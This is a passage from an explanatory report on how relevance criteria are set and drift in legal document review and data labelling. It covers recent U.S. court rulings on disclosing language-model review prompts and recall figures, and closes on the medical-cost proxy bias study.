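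Lawyers had also negotiated a keyword query for this request. Its estimated recall was 89 percent by the older judgments and 2 percent by the new ones, although it returned the same documents. The change in sampling contributed to the difference, since the earlier evaluations had not covered the whole collection. But with so few relevant documents, one mistake in 500 judgments was enough to make the new figure useless. The search systems in the experiment all did badly on this request too, so it had little effect on their average ranking.

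### The comparison with manual review

If reviewers make so many mistakes, lawyers can't assume that having people read every document is the safest method. In a 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack used the Enron results to compare manual review with technology-assisted review. For technology-assisted review, they chose five sets of results from H5 and the University of Waterloo, with an average recall of 77 percent and an average precision of 85 percent.

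Nobody had read all 569,034 messages, so Grossman and Cormack estimated how well the reviewers would have done if they had. They compared the reviewers' first judgments on the samples with the final judgments after appeals, which they treated as correct, and projected the results to the whole collection. They concluded that the two teams had done better than the reviewers would have, although people on those teams had examined only a small fraction of the messages.

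Their 2012 article reports that, in the sample for the request about destroying documents, the reviewers marked 105 documents as relevant, and the authority rejected 50 of these. She also ruled that 169 documents they had rejected were relevant. The reviewers had therefore recognised only 55 of the 224 relevant documents in the sample, about a quarter. On the football request, they recognised 915 of 1,040. These figures do not give recall for the whole collection, because the organisers sampled more heavily from messages that teams had selected.

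The comparison depends on the authorities' rulings in ways that favoured the teams. H5 and Waterloo appealed against most of the judgments on which they disagreed with the reviewers, and each successful appeal replaced the reviewer's judgment with the team's in the final answers. The reviewers could not respond to an appeal or challenge a team's decision. The teams could also question the authority at length while they searched, whereas the reviewers worked mainly from written guidelines. Some of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from better access to the definition of relevance rather than from software.

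Grossman and Cormack also had ties to the work being evaluated. Grossman was the authority for the only request that H5 worked on, and Cormack was a professor at Waterloo. Removing team names reduced the risk of favouritism, and appeals to other authorities also often succeeded, which suggests that reviewers' mistakes were common whoever was ruling. In a fairer test, an authority would have judged a random sample of documents without knowing the reviewers' or the teams' decisions.

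The result is also weak evidence about software in general, because Grossman and Cormack selected two of the most successful of the eleven teams. On the request where H5 reached 76 percent recall, the other two teams reached 20 and 30 percent. The comparison supports the article title's cautious claim that technology-assisted review can be more effective than manual review, at least when a capable team has access to the lawyer who defines relevance. It does not show that a lawyer would do better just by replacing reviewers with software.

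Delgado and colleagues report that the article became the standard scientific reference for parties who wanted to use technology-assisted review, and that judges still cite it. The argument over human reviewers continued. In 2020, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues reported that review by lawyers significantly improves the set of documents a party hands over, compared with relying on software alone. Grossman and Cormack (2021) objected that this finding rested on a material error. Keeling and colleagues denied the error and defended the finding in *Humans Against the Machines*. Grossman and Cormack also pointed to their own evidence that when people screen documents selected by software, precision rises but recall falls, because the reviewers remove some relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones.

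## People whose criteria changed while they were labelling

The topic authorities in the TREC experiments noticed that their view of relevance became more precise as they judged documents. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution, meaning that a person's idea of a class, such as spam or travel-related web pages, changes while she labels examples of it. Her early and late labels then follow different criteria, and a system that learns from them cannot detect the difference.

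### The same 200 pages, four weeks apart

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine-learning experts to label 200 pages and then label them again four weeks later. On average, the experts gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*).

Careless slips could also produce such a figure, but a person who slips equally often in both sessions should change about as many labels from yes to no as from no to yes. For six of the nine experts, the changes were lopsided to a statistically significant degree, which looks more like a change in criteria than carelessness. This isn't proof, because someone who was more careless in one session than in the other could also produce a lopsided pattern.

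Kulesza and colleagues then tried letting people group pages as they labelled them. Someone deciding whether pages are about cats would ordinarily sort them into two piles. With the researchers' tool, she could also make named groups within a pile, such as "lions" or "cat posters". If she later decided that lions don't count, she could move the whole group at once. Another version of the tool suggested a group for each new page and showed her similar pages.

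People who used groups revised their labels significantly more often than people who sorted pages into two piles, and they also labelled more consistently. The revisions may have improved consistency by bringing early labels into line with later ones. Participants also preferred the grouping tool. Amershi gives no labelling times, though naming and filling groups is clearly more work than sorting pages into two piles.

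### Writing criteria for a language model's output

Software developers who use language models have a similar problem when they write rules for checking the output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners try. A language model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Its instructions told it not to extract hashtags. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of automatic checks that would separate good answers from bad ones, with the help of a tool the researchers had built:

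1. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the participant deleted some and usually added one or two.
2. GPT-4 wrote several possible checks for each criterion. Some were short programs, and others were instructions for a model grader, a language model that judges the output in place of a person.
3. Meanwhile, the participant marked sample answers as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool kept the check that agreed best with the participant's marks.

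Two participants chose to mark some answers before they saw any criteria. The others started with criteria, and some of them regretted it. One said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad answer they hadn't thought of. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants first rejected every answer that included anything other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

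Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want Nike in the answer at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same check, a program that looked for the # character, and it matched only the second participant's marks. Further marking could not have fixed this, because all the checks GPT-4 had written for that criterion were based on the same interpretation.

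Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to judge answers, but they work those criteria out by doing the judging. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Those labels would pass a consistency check, even though they misstate what the participant thought.

The study had only nine participants, all of whom had replied to a Twitter post looking for people interested in this problem. The researchers drew their findings from recordings and notes, with no comparison group and no count of how many marks changed. The study therefore shows that criteria drift happens, but not how often. The researchers suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced, but the sessions were too short to test this. The STAIRS lawyers, who knew their documents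 well, were consistent about relevance. Perhaps criteria settle when the collection stays the same, but keep changing when a developer replaces the model and gets new kinds of answers.

### Inconsistency without a change of mind

People also contradict themselves when their criteria have not changed. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) found that people gave inconsistent answers around a quarter of the time across four language-labelling tasks. They also reviewed research in their field and found that studies rarely report whether the same person would give the same label again.

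Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but one came from a recent paper in the participant's field and appeared in both rounds without warning. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less steady. Agreement between the rounds was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

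The importance participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly between rounds. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the number of days between rounds did not explain the inconsistency. The ratings were noisy but showed no clear sign of moving in any direction, so the title's claim that judgement "drifts" is stronger than the data support.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned their AI system to the first-round ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. But ratings of the unchanged idea had risen by more than that, and when the researchers subtracted each person's change on it, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They concluded that tuning a system to one round of ratings gives only a temporary improvement. That is possible, but the corrected figure could plausibly lie anywhere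 from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, and on average almost half of the ideas were the same in both rounds. The result does show why repeating an item is useful, since without the unchanged idea the researchers would have credited the system with the whole 0.29 points.

### A lawyer who changes her mind at email 120

Suppose the investors' lawyer labels 200 emails as fraud or not fraud. At number 120, she decides that aggressive but lawful accounting, such as recording a sale on the earliest date the rules allow, does not count as fraud. She labels the rest without revisiting the earlier emails.

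| What the email shows | First 119 emails | Her label | Last 81 emails | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 18 | Fraud | 12 | Fraud |
| Aggressive but lawful accounting | 12 | Fraud | 8 | Not fraud |
| Neither | 89 | Not fraud | 61 | Not fraud |

A system that learns from these labels gets 20 emails about lawful accounting, 12 of them labelled "fraud". If it can recognise such emails but can't tell the early ones from the late ones, it will give each a 60 percent chance of being fraud. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it will flag them all, as she would have under the definition she abandoned.

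Testing the system against her labels would make matters worse, because the test favours her old definition. A system that follows that definition agrees with 192 of the 200 labels, while one that follows her new definition agrees with only 188.

She could relabel the early emails. Her new definition is narrower, so only the 30 emails she accepted can be mislabelled. She rereads those and changes 12 of the labels. If she had widened the definition, she would have had to reread the 89 she rejected.

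She could instead discard the first 119 labels. This takes no time, but it loses 107 labels that are still right and leaves the system with 12 examples of fraud instead of 30. To replace them, she would have to label 119 new emails rather than reread 30 old ones. The new emails might show her something she hadn't seen, but she can label more emails without discarding the old labels.

If she introduces a third category, for lawful accounting, at number 120, she also has to reread the 30 emails. But if she later changes her mind again and returns to the wide definition, she only has to count the whole category as fraud. *Machine Teaching* (2017) recommends this approach. In its example, someone labelling web pages about gardening can keep botanical gardens as a separate group and decide later whether they belong. The finer labels don't help the learning algorithm, according to the paper, but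 they let the person change the definition without going through the labels again.

The lawyer should probably relabel the 30 emails and put the 12 in their own category, since she would do the same reading either way. But she shouldn't create a category for every doubt. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers working on an Irish lawsuit were very poor at sorting documents into categories, and became slower and worse as the number of categories grew.

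### Learning, carelessness or a new task

Relabelling is the right remedy only if the lawyer learned something from the first 119 emails. She might have been tired and started skipping messages about accounting because they were tedious. Then the late labels are the wrong ones, and changing the early labels to match would spread her mistake. She needs shorter sessions and a second look at the last 81 emails. Or the investors might have dropped part of their claim that afternoon. Then both sets of labels were right when she made them, and she should keep a dated copy of the old ones in case the investors revive that part.

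The labels look the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone could mix a few emails she labelled early on into the later ones without telling her. If she is careless, her answers will probably change on all sorts of emails and in both directions, whereas a change in her definition will shift them on one kind of email and in one direction, and she can probably say why. A change in the claim should appear in the case file.

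Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) warn in *Revolt* against assuming that inconsistent labels come from carelessness. Honest workers interpret incomplete or ambiguous labelling guidelines differently, so screening out poor workers does not solve the problem.

Yet a consistent change with a reason behind it can still be a mistake. The reviewers in the Irish case were experienced barristers (court lawyers) sorting the documents of a failed insurance company. Over time, some developed their own view of relevance, although their briefing notes gave the correct criterion. In one group of four, a reviewer was still marking 97 percent of a batch as relevant when two colleagues at the same stage were down to 15 and 3 percent, and the fourth had finished. Some of these reviewers had come to associate certain phrases with relevance, usually wrongly, and others had lost track. Harbison and colleagues thought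 that in many cases the reviewer had arrived at a different understanding and was not strictly wrong. They saw reviewers lose track more often the longer a review went on, but they were observing a working project and did not measure the causes.

Whether a change in criteria is progress or error depends partly on whose search it is. The investors' lawyer can redefine what she is looking for because the search is her own, but a hired reviewer who does the same produces labels for something the client did not ask for. In the Irish project, each reviewer also judged 10 percent of a partner's documents, which quickly revealed when someone's criteria had drifted but did not prevent it.

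### Fixing the criterion in advance

A change of criterion can also benefit the person who makes it. Suppose a search of the 200 emails finds 27 of the 30 that show fraud but only 3 of the 20 about lawful accounting. Under the wide definition, its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. If the company's lawyer decides that lawful accounting does not count, recall rises to 27 out of 30, or 90 percent, although the search has found no more emails. He may have the same reason as the investors' lawyer, but the change also makes the search easier for him to defend in court.

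Harbison and colleagues believe that reviewers judged samples of discarded documents by a stricter standard than they had used in the main review. A stricter standard raises the recall figure, because fewer of the discards count as relevant. One criterion was so vague that the reviewers could justify rejecting nearly everything in the sample, which produced recall figures of 98 and 100 percent.

The original reviewers' incentive to protect their own work may not be the whole explanation. They judged the discards once for each of ten criteria, as did a different pair of reviewers, and the different pair's judgements gave the higher recall for six of the ten. The discards also came from a commercial product that competed with software by Grossman and Cormack, two of the paper's authors.

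Fixing the criterion before anyone sees a document would stop people from changing it for convenience, but also from refining it as they learn. Chang and colleagues say that complete guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write even for seemingly simple concepts, and Shankar's participants discovered some of their rules only by marking answers. If the investors' lawyer had to keep her first definition, 20 of the 50 emails she accepted would be of no use to her. Writing a criterion down also doesn't ensure that people follow it, as the barristers' briefing notes show.

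It is also hard for an observer to tell which kind of change occurred. The two practitioners who relaxed their rule from "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do.

A better safeguard is to fix the criterion after labelling a trial batch but before anyone draws the sample that will measure recall. During the trial, the lawyer can change her criterion as often as she likes, applying each change to the labels she has already made. Whoever judges the sample should not know which documents the search discarded, a precaution the STAIRS researchers took. If the sample reveals a flaw in the criterion, she can still change it, provided she reports recall under both versions. The extra work is worth it when someone else has to rely on the recall figure. A person who searches only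 for herself needs the safeguard less, because she gains nothing by making her search look better than it was.

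## Review instructions written for a language model, and the courts

Lawyers who use a language model to sort documents have to write down their criterion. The model can then apply it to hundreds of thousands of documents without learning from labelled examples. But these lawyers usually work for the side that has to hand over the documents. In 2026, American judges began to decide how much the other side may learn about such instructions and about how well they worked.

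### From labelled examples to written instructions

Relativity aiR, one such product, uses a model to compare the text of each document with criteria in ordinary language. It returns a recommendation, passages from the document and a reason. This description comes from ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, a trade publication article that draws on the vendor's documentation.

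Suppose the company accused of inflating its sales uses such a model to answer the investors' request. Its lawyers would work roughly like this:

1. They write a summary of the case, with the names of the people involved and any nicknames they know of, and a criterion that says what counts as relevant and what does not.
2. They run these instructions on a sample of emails and label the same emails themselves.
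3. They read the emails on which they and the model disagree. Sometimes the model has misapplied the instructions, sometimes the instructions left something out, and sometimes the lawyers made a mistake. They revise the instructions and run them again.
4. They run the final version on all the emails under review.
5. They check random samples of the emails that the model accepted and of those it rejected.

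Older software learned from the lawyers' labels, so a lawyer who changed her mind partway through had to correct her early labels. With a language model, she can add a sentence about lawful accounting to the instructions and run the model on the collection again, though she still has to relabel the emails she uses for testing.

The sample in step 2 is hard to choose. If 1 percent of the emails are relevant, a random sample of 200 will contain about two relevant ones, far too few to reveal what the instructions miss. The lawyers can add relevant emails they already know about, but those will tend to resemble what they had in mind when they wrote the instructions. If they revise the instructions five times against the same sample, they may end up with wording that suits those 200 emails but few others. The final test therefore needs emails that nobody used for the revisions.

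A mistake in the instructions also affects the whole collection in the same way. If the lawyers forget to mention outside consultants, the model may reject the consultants' emails in every mailbox. Twenty hired reviewers would probably have disagreed about those emails, and one of them might have asked the lawyers. But once the lawyers notice the mistake, they can correct the instructions in a minute.

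Accuracy therefore depends on the instructions and documents as well as the model. The investors can't use a figure from a vendor's demonstration or another lawsuit to determine how many relevant emails this company's review missed. They need results from a test on the company's own emails, and the company has both the emails and the results.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn planned to search the files of 19 employees with 25 keyword queries, then have Relativity aiR decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant. It gave the plaintiffs the queries on 15 May 2026. When they asked for more information, LinkedIn explained that it had used no labelled examples to train the system, that the model would make the final decisions,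 and that people would check samples from each category.

The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the keyword stage, run the model on everything in the 19 employees' files, and disclose how well the review had performed, including its elusion, its error rate and the number of people checking it. Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, denied all three demands in an order she signed on 30 June.

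Beeler held that filtering by keywords before a machine review was reasonable and proportionate, and cited two cases in which courts had approved the same sequence. The plaintiffs had argued that the search strings would "artificially reduce" the number of documents the model saw. According to *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), a commentary by Minerva26, which sells a database of discovery rulings, Beeler accepted that this concern "might be warranted" if they had shown that the strings were too narrow. But they had objected to filtering in general rather than to particular strings, and had raised no concerns when they received the strings. She ordered both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree on specific changes.

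Cost also weighed against the plaintiffs. Two of the employees had about 800 gigabytes of files between them, and all 19 had several terabytes. Even if a language model reads documents cheaply, LinkedIn would still have to process and store the files and pay people to check the results.

Beeler denied the request for the performance figures partly because of a protocol the two sides had negotiated in 2023. It required a party to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, which she took to include the language model. LinkedIn had disclosed this and more. She also relied on the courts' general dislike of "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to know how the other side conducted its search. A party has to identify a specific deficiency before making such a demand. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that Beeler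 rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the number of documents reviewed was enough to justify the request.

The plaintiffs did not challenge the most novel part of the plan, letting a language model make the final decisions. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the order the first federal decision to accept this, but acknowledges that the judge did not question it either. The order therefore isn't evidence that the model was accurate. A British tribunal had been more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It considered such tools generally acceptable when they assisted human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that they could handle such a complex case.

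### How filtering hides missed documents

The plaintiffs were right in principle to worry about the search strings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company in the fraud case has 100,000 emails, 1,000 of them relevant. Its keyword queries keep 20,000 emails, including 500 of the relevant ones. The language model reads these 20,000 and accepts 600, of which 450 are relevant.

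| | Emails the model read | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Relevant emails | 500 | 1,000 |
| Relevant emails found | 450 | 450 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Discarded emails | 19,400 | 99,400 |
| Relevant emails among the discards | 50 | 550 |
| Elusion | about 0.3% | about 0.6% |

The company could truthfully report that its model had 90 percent recall, although the search as a whole missed more than half of the relevant emails. Overall recall is the recall of the keyword stage multiplied by the model's recall on the emails that stage kept, or 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A perfect model would raise it only to 50 percent. If better queries kept 800 of the relevant emails instead of 500, and the model still found 90 percent of those, overall recall would be 72 percent.

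Dropping the keyword stage might not raise recall to 90 percent, because the emails the queries missed may be harder for the model to recognise too. If the model recognised only 300 of those 500, the search would find 750 of the 1,000. That would still be a large improvement, but the model would have to read five times as many emails.

Nobody outside LinkedIn knows how many relevant documents its 25 search strings missed. The STAIRS searchers missed most of the relevant documents with keyword queries, but they had to keep their results short enough for a lawyer to read. A lawyer can write much broader queries when a language model filters the results, since the model will remove most of the irrelevant ones.

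The figures the plaintiffs demanded might not have answered their objection. An elusion estimate for the 204,444 documents would measure what the model missed among them, but not what the search strings had already excluded. Measuring that would require a sample of the excluded documents. In the example, a random sample of 2,400 from the 80,000 excluded emails would contain about 15 relevant ones, enough to show that the queries had missed hundreds. At the 20 to 25 documents an hour that Oard and Webber cite, a reviewer could read the sample in 96 to 120 hours. This would cost much less than running the model on everything, and the plaintiffs might have had a better chance with such a request, although Beeler could have refused it for the same reason, the lack of a specific deficiency.

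ComplexDiscovery notes that only the side holding the documents can measure elusion. After *Schulte*, a party that wants the figure has to show a gap in the documents it received, and the best evidence of a gap is often the figure itself. The plaintiffs may still find other evidence, such as a reply without the email it answers, the absence of an important employee's messages, or the same correspondence obtained from another company. They can also check the search strings for missing words. But such clues reveal particular missing documents and don't show whether recall was 45 or 90 percent.

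The order does not bind other judges, and Beeler's reasoning depended on a protocol that required very little. Still, in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) call the answer reassuring, for now, to parties that hand over documents.

### The protocol in James v. Cerebras Systems

A week later, Robert Illman, another magistrate judge in the same district, approved a protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that gives the other side nearly everything the LinkedIn plaintiffs had wanted. In that case, authors accuse a maker of AI chips of training its own language models on pirated books. Both sides negotiated the protocol and asked the judge to approve it, so he did not impose disclosure over anyone's objection.

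If either side uses a language model to decide which documents to hand over, it has to disclose, among other things:

- the model, its version and where it runs;
- how it chose the documents for the model to read, including any keyword filtering, and which types of document it left out;
- all prompts, meaning the written instructions to the model, and any change to them within three business days;
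- how often it revised the prompts and how the revisions changed the results;
- the estimated base rate, recall, precision and elusion.

The protocol also addresses the problem the LinkedIn plaintiffs raised. A party that wants to combine keyword filtering with a language model must announce this beforehand, compare the number of documents with and without the combination, and let the other side examine a sample of the excluded documents. In the podcast episode *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger, a lawyer who runs Minerva26, considers this one of the protocol's most important provisions, because each method misses some relevant documents and the second cannot recover what the first has removed.

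To estimate elusion, the party has to sample the documents that the model rejected, with 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. This takes about 2,400 documents, compared with about 385 for the 5-point margin that Twigger says is common.

Even the larger sample can leave recall very uncertain. The search described at the beginning of this report found 500 relevant emails and missed another 500 among 98,750 discards. A sample of 2,400 discards would contain about 12 relevant emails on average, but could easily contain as few as 6 or as many as 19. The company would then estimate recall at anywhere from 67 percent down to 39 percent. A margin of 2 points is wide here because the missed emails make up only half a percent of the discards.

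If elusion exceeds 3 percent, the parties have to discuss the problem and correct it. Twigger describes this limit as fairly aggressive, but how strict it is depends on the base rate. When 10 percent of the documents are relevant and the model's precision is 80 percent, the model needs about 73 percent recall to stay within the limit. When 1 percent are relevant, even a model that rejected every document would pass. The other side would notice this because it would also receive the base rate and recall. Still, the protocol would be stricter if it set a minimum for recall. Twigger says that courts and lawyers have generally treated recall of 70 to 80 percent as defensible.

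Neither the federal rules nor the judge required the parties to agree to any of this, and Twigger said that she would never have done so herself. She suspects that past experience led to the agreement. The law firm defending Cerebras also represents OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where OpenAI lost most of its disputes over disclosure and had to hand over the information anyway. Agreeing on terms at the start may have looked cheaper than arguing about each one. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*, an alert from a vendor of legal software, praises the agreement as an example of proper preparation and cooperation. But the parties agreed to the protocol before any review under it had taken place, so the praise is for its design. It is not yet clear whether lawyers can keep up with the three-day deadline.

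### The prompts behind an expert's opinion

In the third case, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The group hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert witness, and told Shell that she had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents the defendants had handed over. In her testimony, Oreskes compared the AI to a sieve that identified all the documents that could bear on a question.

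Shell wanted the prompts, but the group replied that Oreskes had used only "search terms", not prompts, and that it had already disclosed those terms. However, her research assistant had referred to prompts in his own written statement. In May 2026, magistrate judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose any prompts or queries that her team had used, or to state formally after a diligent search that it had no more. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) quotes his reasoning that an expert's methods are open to examination, and that the way Oreskes reduced the documents to a manageable set was one of her methods.

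The group objected, and in November 2026 district judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added a second ground. Federal rules require an expert's report to set out the basis for her opinions, and he held that the prompts that determined which documents she reviewed are part of that basis. On this reasoning, an expert must disclose such prompts with her report, even if the other side hasn't asked for them.

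A filter can bias an expert's opinion even if the expert fairly reads every document it lets through. If a historian asks a model for memos in which managers acknowledged a danger, she will not receive the ones in which other managers doubted it, and may conclude that the company's managers agreed. Shell could not check for this effect by rereading all of its own documents, because it needed to know how the expert's team had selected from them.

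Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, which appeared while the objection was pending, argued that the legal basis for Farrish's order was thin. Farrish had treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, not as the equivalent of keyword searches or conversations with a research assistant. His order might extend to any use of AI for preliminary sorting, whether or not the expert considered the results. That worry is reasonable when an expert tries an idea and abandons it, but it is less persuasive here because the prompts helped determine what Oreskes read.

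The ruling may come too late to help Shell much. The group had said that nobody stored the experimental prompts, and according to Minerva26, no complete record of them exists. The Cerebras protocol avoids this problem by requiring each side to log its prompts from the start.

Oliver's second ground does not apply to LinkedIn's review. Expert witnesses have to explain the basis of their opinions, whereas a party answering a request for documents only has to make a reasonable search. In both cases, though, someone with an interest in the outcome wrote the criterion, and the other side saw only the documents that criterion selected.

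### Who gains from a narrow instruction

The company in the fraud case has an obvious reason to prefer a narrow criterion. Suppose the investors ask for all documents about recording sales early, and 1,000 emails qualify on a fair reading of the request, but the company's lawyers tell the model to accept an email only if it states that someone recorded a sale before delivery. That instruction covers 600 of the 1,000 emails and leaves out those in which managers discuss what to tell the auditors.

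The company's lawyers also label the test sample, using the same criterion. Suppose their keyword queries keep half of the 600 emails and the model finds 270 of those 300. They can report a recall of 90 percent, but the investors will receive only 27 percent of what they asked for.

This doesn't require dishonesty, because the investors' request is ambiguous and lawyers who owe loyalty to their client tend to resolve doubts in the client's favour. They did so long before language models existed, when they briefed human reviewers or labelled examples for older software. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), by Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano, describes ways in which mistakes or deliberate abuse could distort a review that used the older software. It concludes that abuse was possible but largely preventable with the right checks.

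A language model makes narrowing easier, because a lawyer can exclude a whole subject with one sentence. It also leaves better evidence of the exclusion. Anyone allowed to read the instructions can see that the model was told to ignore conversations with auditors, whereas an exclusion hidden in thousands of labels is difficult to find.

The company also has reasons not to make the criterion too narrow. Its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and ComplexDiscovery points out that when nobody reads most of the documents, that inquiry consists largely of writing and testing the prompts. If a witness later mentions an email that the search should have found, the company may have to repeat the review and explain its instructions to an angry judge. A lawyer who fears this may choose a broad criterion, and the topic authorities in the TREC experiments also took this risk into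 account. The investors gain from a broad criterion and may welcome the cost it imposes on the company.

### Whether the other side should see the prompts

The argument for disclosure is that the prompt contains the criterion. The investors' lawyer wrote a request, the company's lawyers replaced it with their own words, and the model acted only on those. Unless she can read the prompt, she can't tell whether the company looked for what she asked for. If she reads it before the review, she can object to an exclusion while it is still easy to correct. She also has reason to ask early because Beeler, in *Schulte*, expected the plaintiffs to make specific objections, and she can't do that without seeing the instructions.

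Lawyers object mainly on the grounds of work product, the material they prepare for a lawsuit, which American law generally protects from the other side. To instruct the model well, the company's lawyers should tell it who matters, what the managers' nicknames mean and which events look suspicious. Handing over these instructions would show the investors where the defence is weak. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) expresses surprise that the Cerebras parties did not claim this protection for their prompts. Twigger notes that judges had protected prompts in two other cases, but those prompts were about how to argue a case. The law is less settled on prompts about which documents to hand over.

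Disclosure could also make the reviews worse. Lawyers who know that their opponents will read every draft may leave useful information out of the prompt, or leave mistakes uncorrected because each change invites an argument. Disclosure is also expensive. Twigger doubts that parties without substantial resources and sophisticated vendors could meet the Cerebras protocol's demands, and she thinks the gap between them and wealthy litigants is growing.

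Some of these objections apply to the full prompt but not to the criterion within it. The company could disclose its rules for what counts as relevant, including every exclusion, and keep its summary of the case private. A lawyer could still narrow the search through the summary, for instance by describing the dispute as one about a single customer. If the investors had grounds for suspicion, a judge could read the private part. The Cerebras protocol similarly lets a party withhold prompts it considers proprietary, but the party must list them and let the other side's lawyers inspect them.

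Even the full prompt would not show how well the search worked, because a fair-sounding instruction can fail on emails full of private jokes. To find out, the investors' lawyer would need to judge for herself a random sample of the emails that the company excluded, whether by keywords or by the model. Her judgements would test the company's criterion as well as the model. The company can fairly object that it does not owe her irrelevant emails, some of which will be private or confidential. The Cerebras protocol lets the authors' lawyers examine such a sample when Cerebras combines two methods. Where the parties have not agreed to this, a neutral lawyer could read the sample and report only how many of the emails fall within the investors' request.

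## Medical cost used as a measure of medical need

A hospital that wants to know which patients will need help next year can't look at examples and judge them, as the lawyers in these cases could with emails, so it trains software on labels taken from records kept for another purpose. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm whose label was the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

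### From benefit to need to cost

Health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex health problems. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Insurance records don't include a measure of need, so developers train the algorithms to predict cost instead.

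The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The claims included age, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but the developers left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

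Cost was a sensible choice in some respects. Sick people generally receive more care, insurers record what they pay for it, and health systems ran the programmes partly to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. In a later talk, Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, suggested a deeper reason, that people often equate using health care with health.

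### Equal scores and unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It included the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records, so the researchers could compare the scores with illness as well as with cost.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than White patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

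Their costs, however, were nearly the same. Among patients with the highest 5 percent of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Black patients could be sicker and still cost about the same because hospitals and doctors provided them less care than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes from earlier research, including transport, jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They did not measure how much each contributed.

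An accurate prediction of cost can misrepresent how sick a patient is. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a White patient but only $2,400 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each receive $12,000 of care a year. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker.

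Better predictions of cost would not solve this problem and may make it worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2024) revisited the case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* and found that adding predictors can improve the prediction of a proxy while worsening the prediction of the outcome it stands for. For instance, a record of past specialist appointments helps predict cost partly because it shows who has access to specialists.

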